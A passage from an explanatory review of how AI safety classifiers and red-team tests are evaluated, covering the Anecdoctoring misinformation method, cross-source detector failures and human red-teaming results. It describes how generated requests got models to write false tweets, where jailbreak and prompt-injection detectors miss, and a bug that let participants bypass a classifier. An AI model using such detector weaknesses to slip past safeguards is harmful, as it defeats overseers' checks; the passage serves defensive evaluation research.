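Cunningham and colleagues also tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, the best probe let only about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The team used only exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used to train a classifier. This makes the test fairer, but it also suggests that other attackers' exchanges were used in training at some point. If so, the later results can't be attributed to synthetic data alone.

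### Misinformation tests built from fact-checks

Some harms leave a public record that a generator can start from. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) used 9,815 fact-checking articles on misleading claims from 2022 to 2024, in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. A clustering program grouped similar claims into 501 narratives and dropped isolated claims. For each narrative, GPT-4o built a knowledge graph, which lists the people, places and organisations involved and the links between them, and then wrote a request for a matching false tweet. An author who knew the language and the country reviewed every request.

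The table shows how often four models complied, in per cent.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 55.4 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

Within India, requests in Hindi succeeded slightly more often than those in English against all four models. Within the United States, Spanish made little difference to the GPT models but made both Llama models much safer. The narratives differ between languages, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of language.

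Grouping the claims raised the success rate more than using the graph did. Against GPT-4o, requests based on a single claim succeeded 69.0% of the time, those based on a whole cluster 86.1%, and those with the graph 89.6%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as single claims worked best against it. As with localised prompts, a higher success rate does not prove that a request is more like what a real propagandist would type.

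The main argument for using local sources is that their content differs between countries. None of the five people who appeared most often in the American narratives were among the top five in the Indian ones, while the lists for two languages in the same country were very similar. Translating American requests into Hindi would therefore miss most of what circulates in India. Cuevas and colleagues did not run translated requests for comparison, so it is unknown how much would be lost.

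The claims are real, but GPT-4o wrote the requests, and nobody knows whether the people who spread these stories would ask a chatbot for help in this way. The requests had already passed GPT-4o's safeguards once, which may inflate its success rate. The results changed little when Llama wrote the requests instead.

Cuevas and colleagues count more than 70 countries with fact-checking data, so the method could reach many languages that have no red-team data. It is harder to extend to other harms because misinformation has to be public to work and so leaves an archive, while a plot to make a weapon usually leaves none.

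### Detectors on unfamiliar sources

When no attackers are available, a developer can at least keep an entire source of data out of training and use it as the test. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public collections containing about 105,000 prompts in total. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text such as office emails. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models and scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt.

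With Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when each test collection was new to the classifier. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers may explain some of the drop, because their scales can differ, but accuracy within individual collections fell too. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% for one collection and by only 1 point for another. A developer can't tell in advance how far accuracy will fall in a new domain.

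LLMail, a collection of prompt injections from an attack contest, is closer to a test against human attackers. A classifier that was not trained on it caught 71% of its attacks. Results depended heavily on the underlying model. On InjecAgent, another collection not used in training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, and the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

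Classifiers may have learned to recognise the collections, as SEALGuard may have done, because six contain only attacks and five only harmless text, and a separate classifier could name the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, which was even larger, at 12.5 points, among collections that mix attacks and harmless text.

To look for such shortcuts directly, Fomin broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that ideally each stand for one concept, and measured how much of its weight each feature kept when a collection was left out:

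$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without collection $i$. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.06 when one collection is missing, $r_j$ is 0.03, and the feature mostly indicated that collection. In Llama, 14 of the 50 most important features lost at least half their weight in this way. But removing those 14 barely changed the score, because other features took over, and seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

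Thresholds may not work on data from a new source either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of the Gate AI system that sets one threshold at a low false-alarm rate, then tests it on datasets left out of training.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on synthetic data work on mostly human-written data. The probes are meant to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, which need not be attacks. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on telltale words, so the team varied the situations, tone and language and removed examples that were easy to classify from their words alone. The probes' average ranking score was above 0.91 on six other datasets, five of them human-written.

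With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. If 1,000 conversations in a million were high-stakes, the probe would find 430 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. When the harm is rare, a detector like this is accurate enough to select conversations for closer checking, but not to block them by itself.

The filtering also missed some shortcuts. The probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the team removed the word "emergency". The probes did especially poorly on a mental-health dataset that the team had kept out of development, scoring below nearly all the language models they were compared with, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. GPT-4o labelled the test data too, so even a good score on this dataset would show only that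 the probes agree with GPT-4o, not that they can find people who are actually at risk.

Adding 32 real labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes a lot, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available. McKenzie and colleagues could not try this on the mental-health set, which had no examples set aside for training.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers prompt injection in professional settings, with 500 prompts each for medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks from a fixed instruction to use each field's vocabulary. The benchmark can show whether a detector works on legal or medical language, but it doesn't test the detector on real cases.

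### What human attackers can reveal

People can attack parts of a system that a set of prompts would never test. During Anthropic's paid programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that a software error had let participants see up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. A better classifier would not have fixed this error or the scoring weaknesses that other participants exploited, as described above.

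An exercise that finds no gap doesn't prove that there is none. If none of 183 participants succeeds, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 1.6%, using the usual 95% upper limit of $3/n$. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%, which is below that limit. How many of a million users would succeed depends on how many are as skilled and persistent as the participants.

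The participants also differ from real attackers. Anthropic selected people for its paid programme partly on their experience and ethical judgement, which should exclude anyone who wants a weapon. They got more feedback than a criminal would, but they earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek a more dangerous one. The results also depend on the questions chosen, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten and more than 30 on the easiest.

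Most participants in such exercises probably write in English or another major language. Their failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that it would hold in Khmer, even if the training data included Khmer translations. Translating their best attempts may not be enough, since the attacks in *ROK-FORTRESS* were less effective in Korean. A developer would need Khmer speakers who can revise an attack when it fails, and others who can judge the answers.
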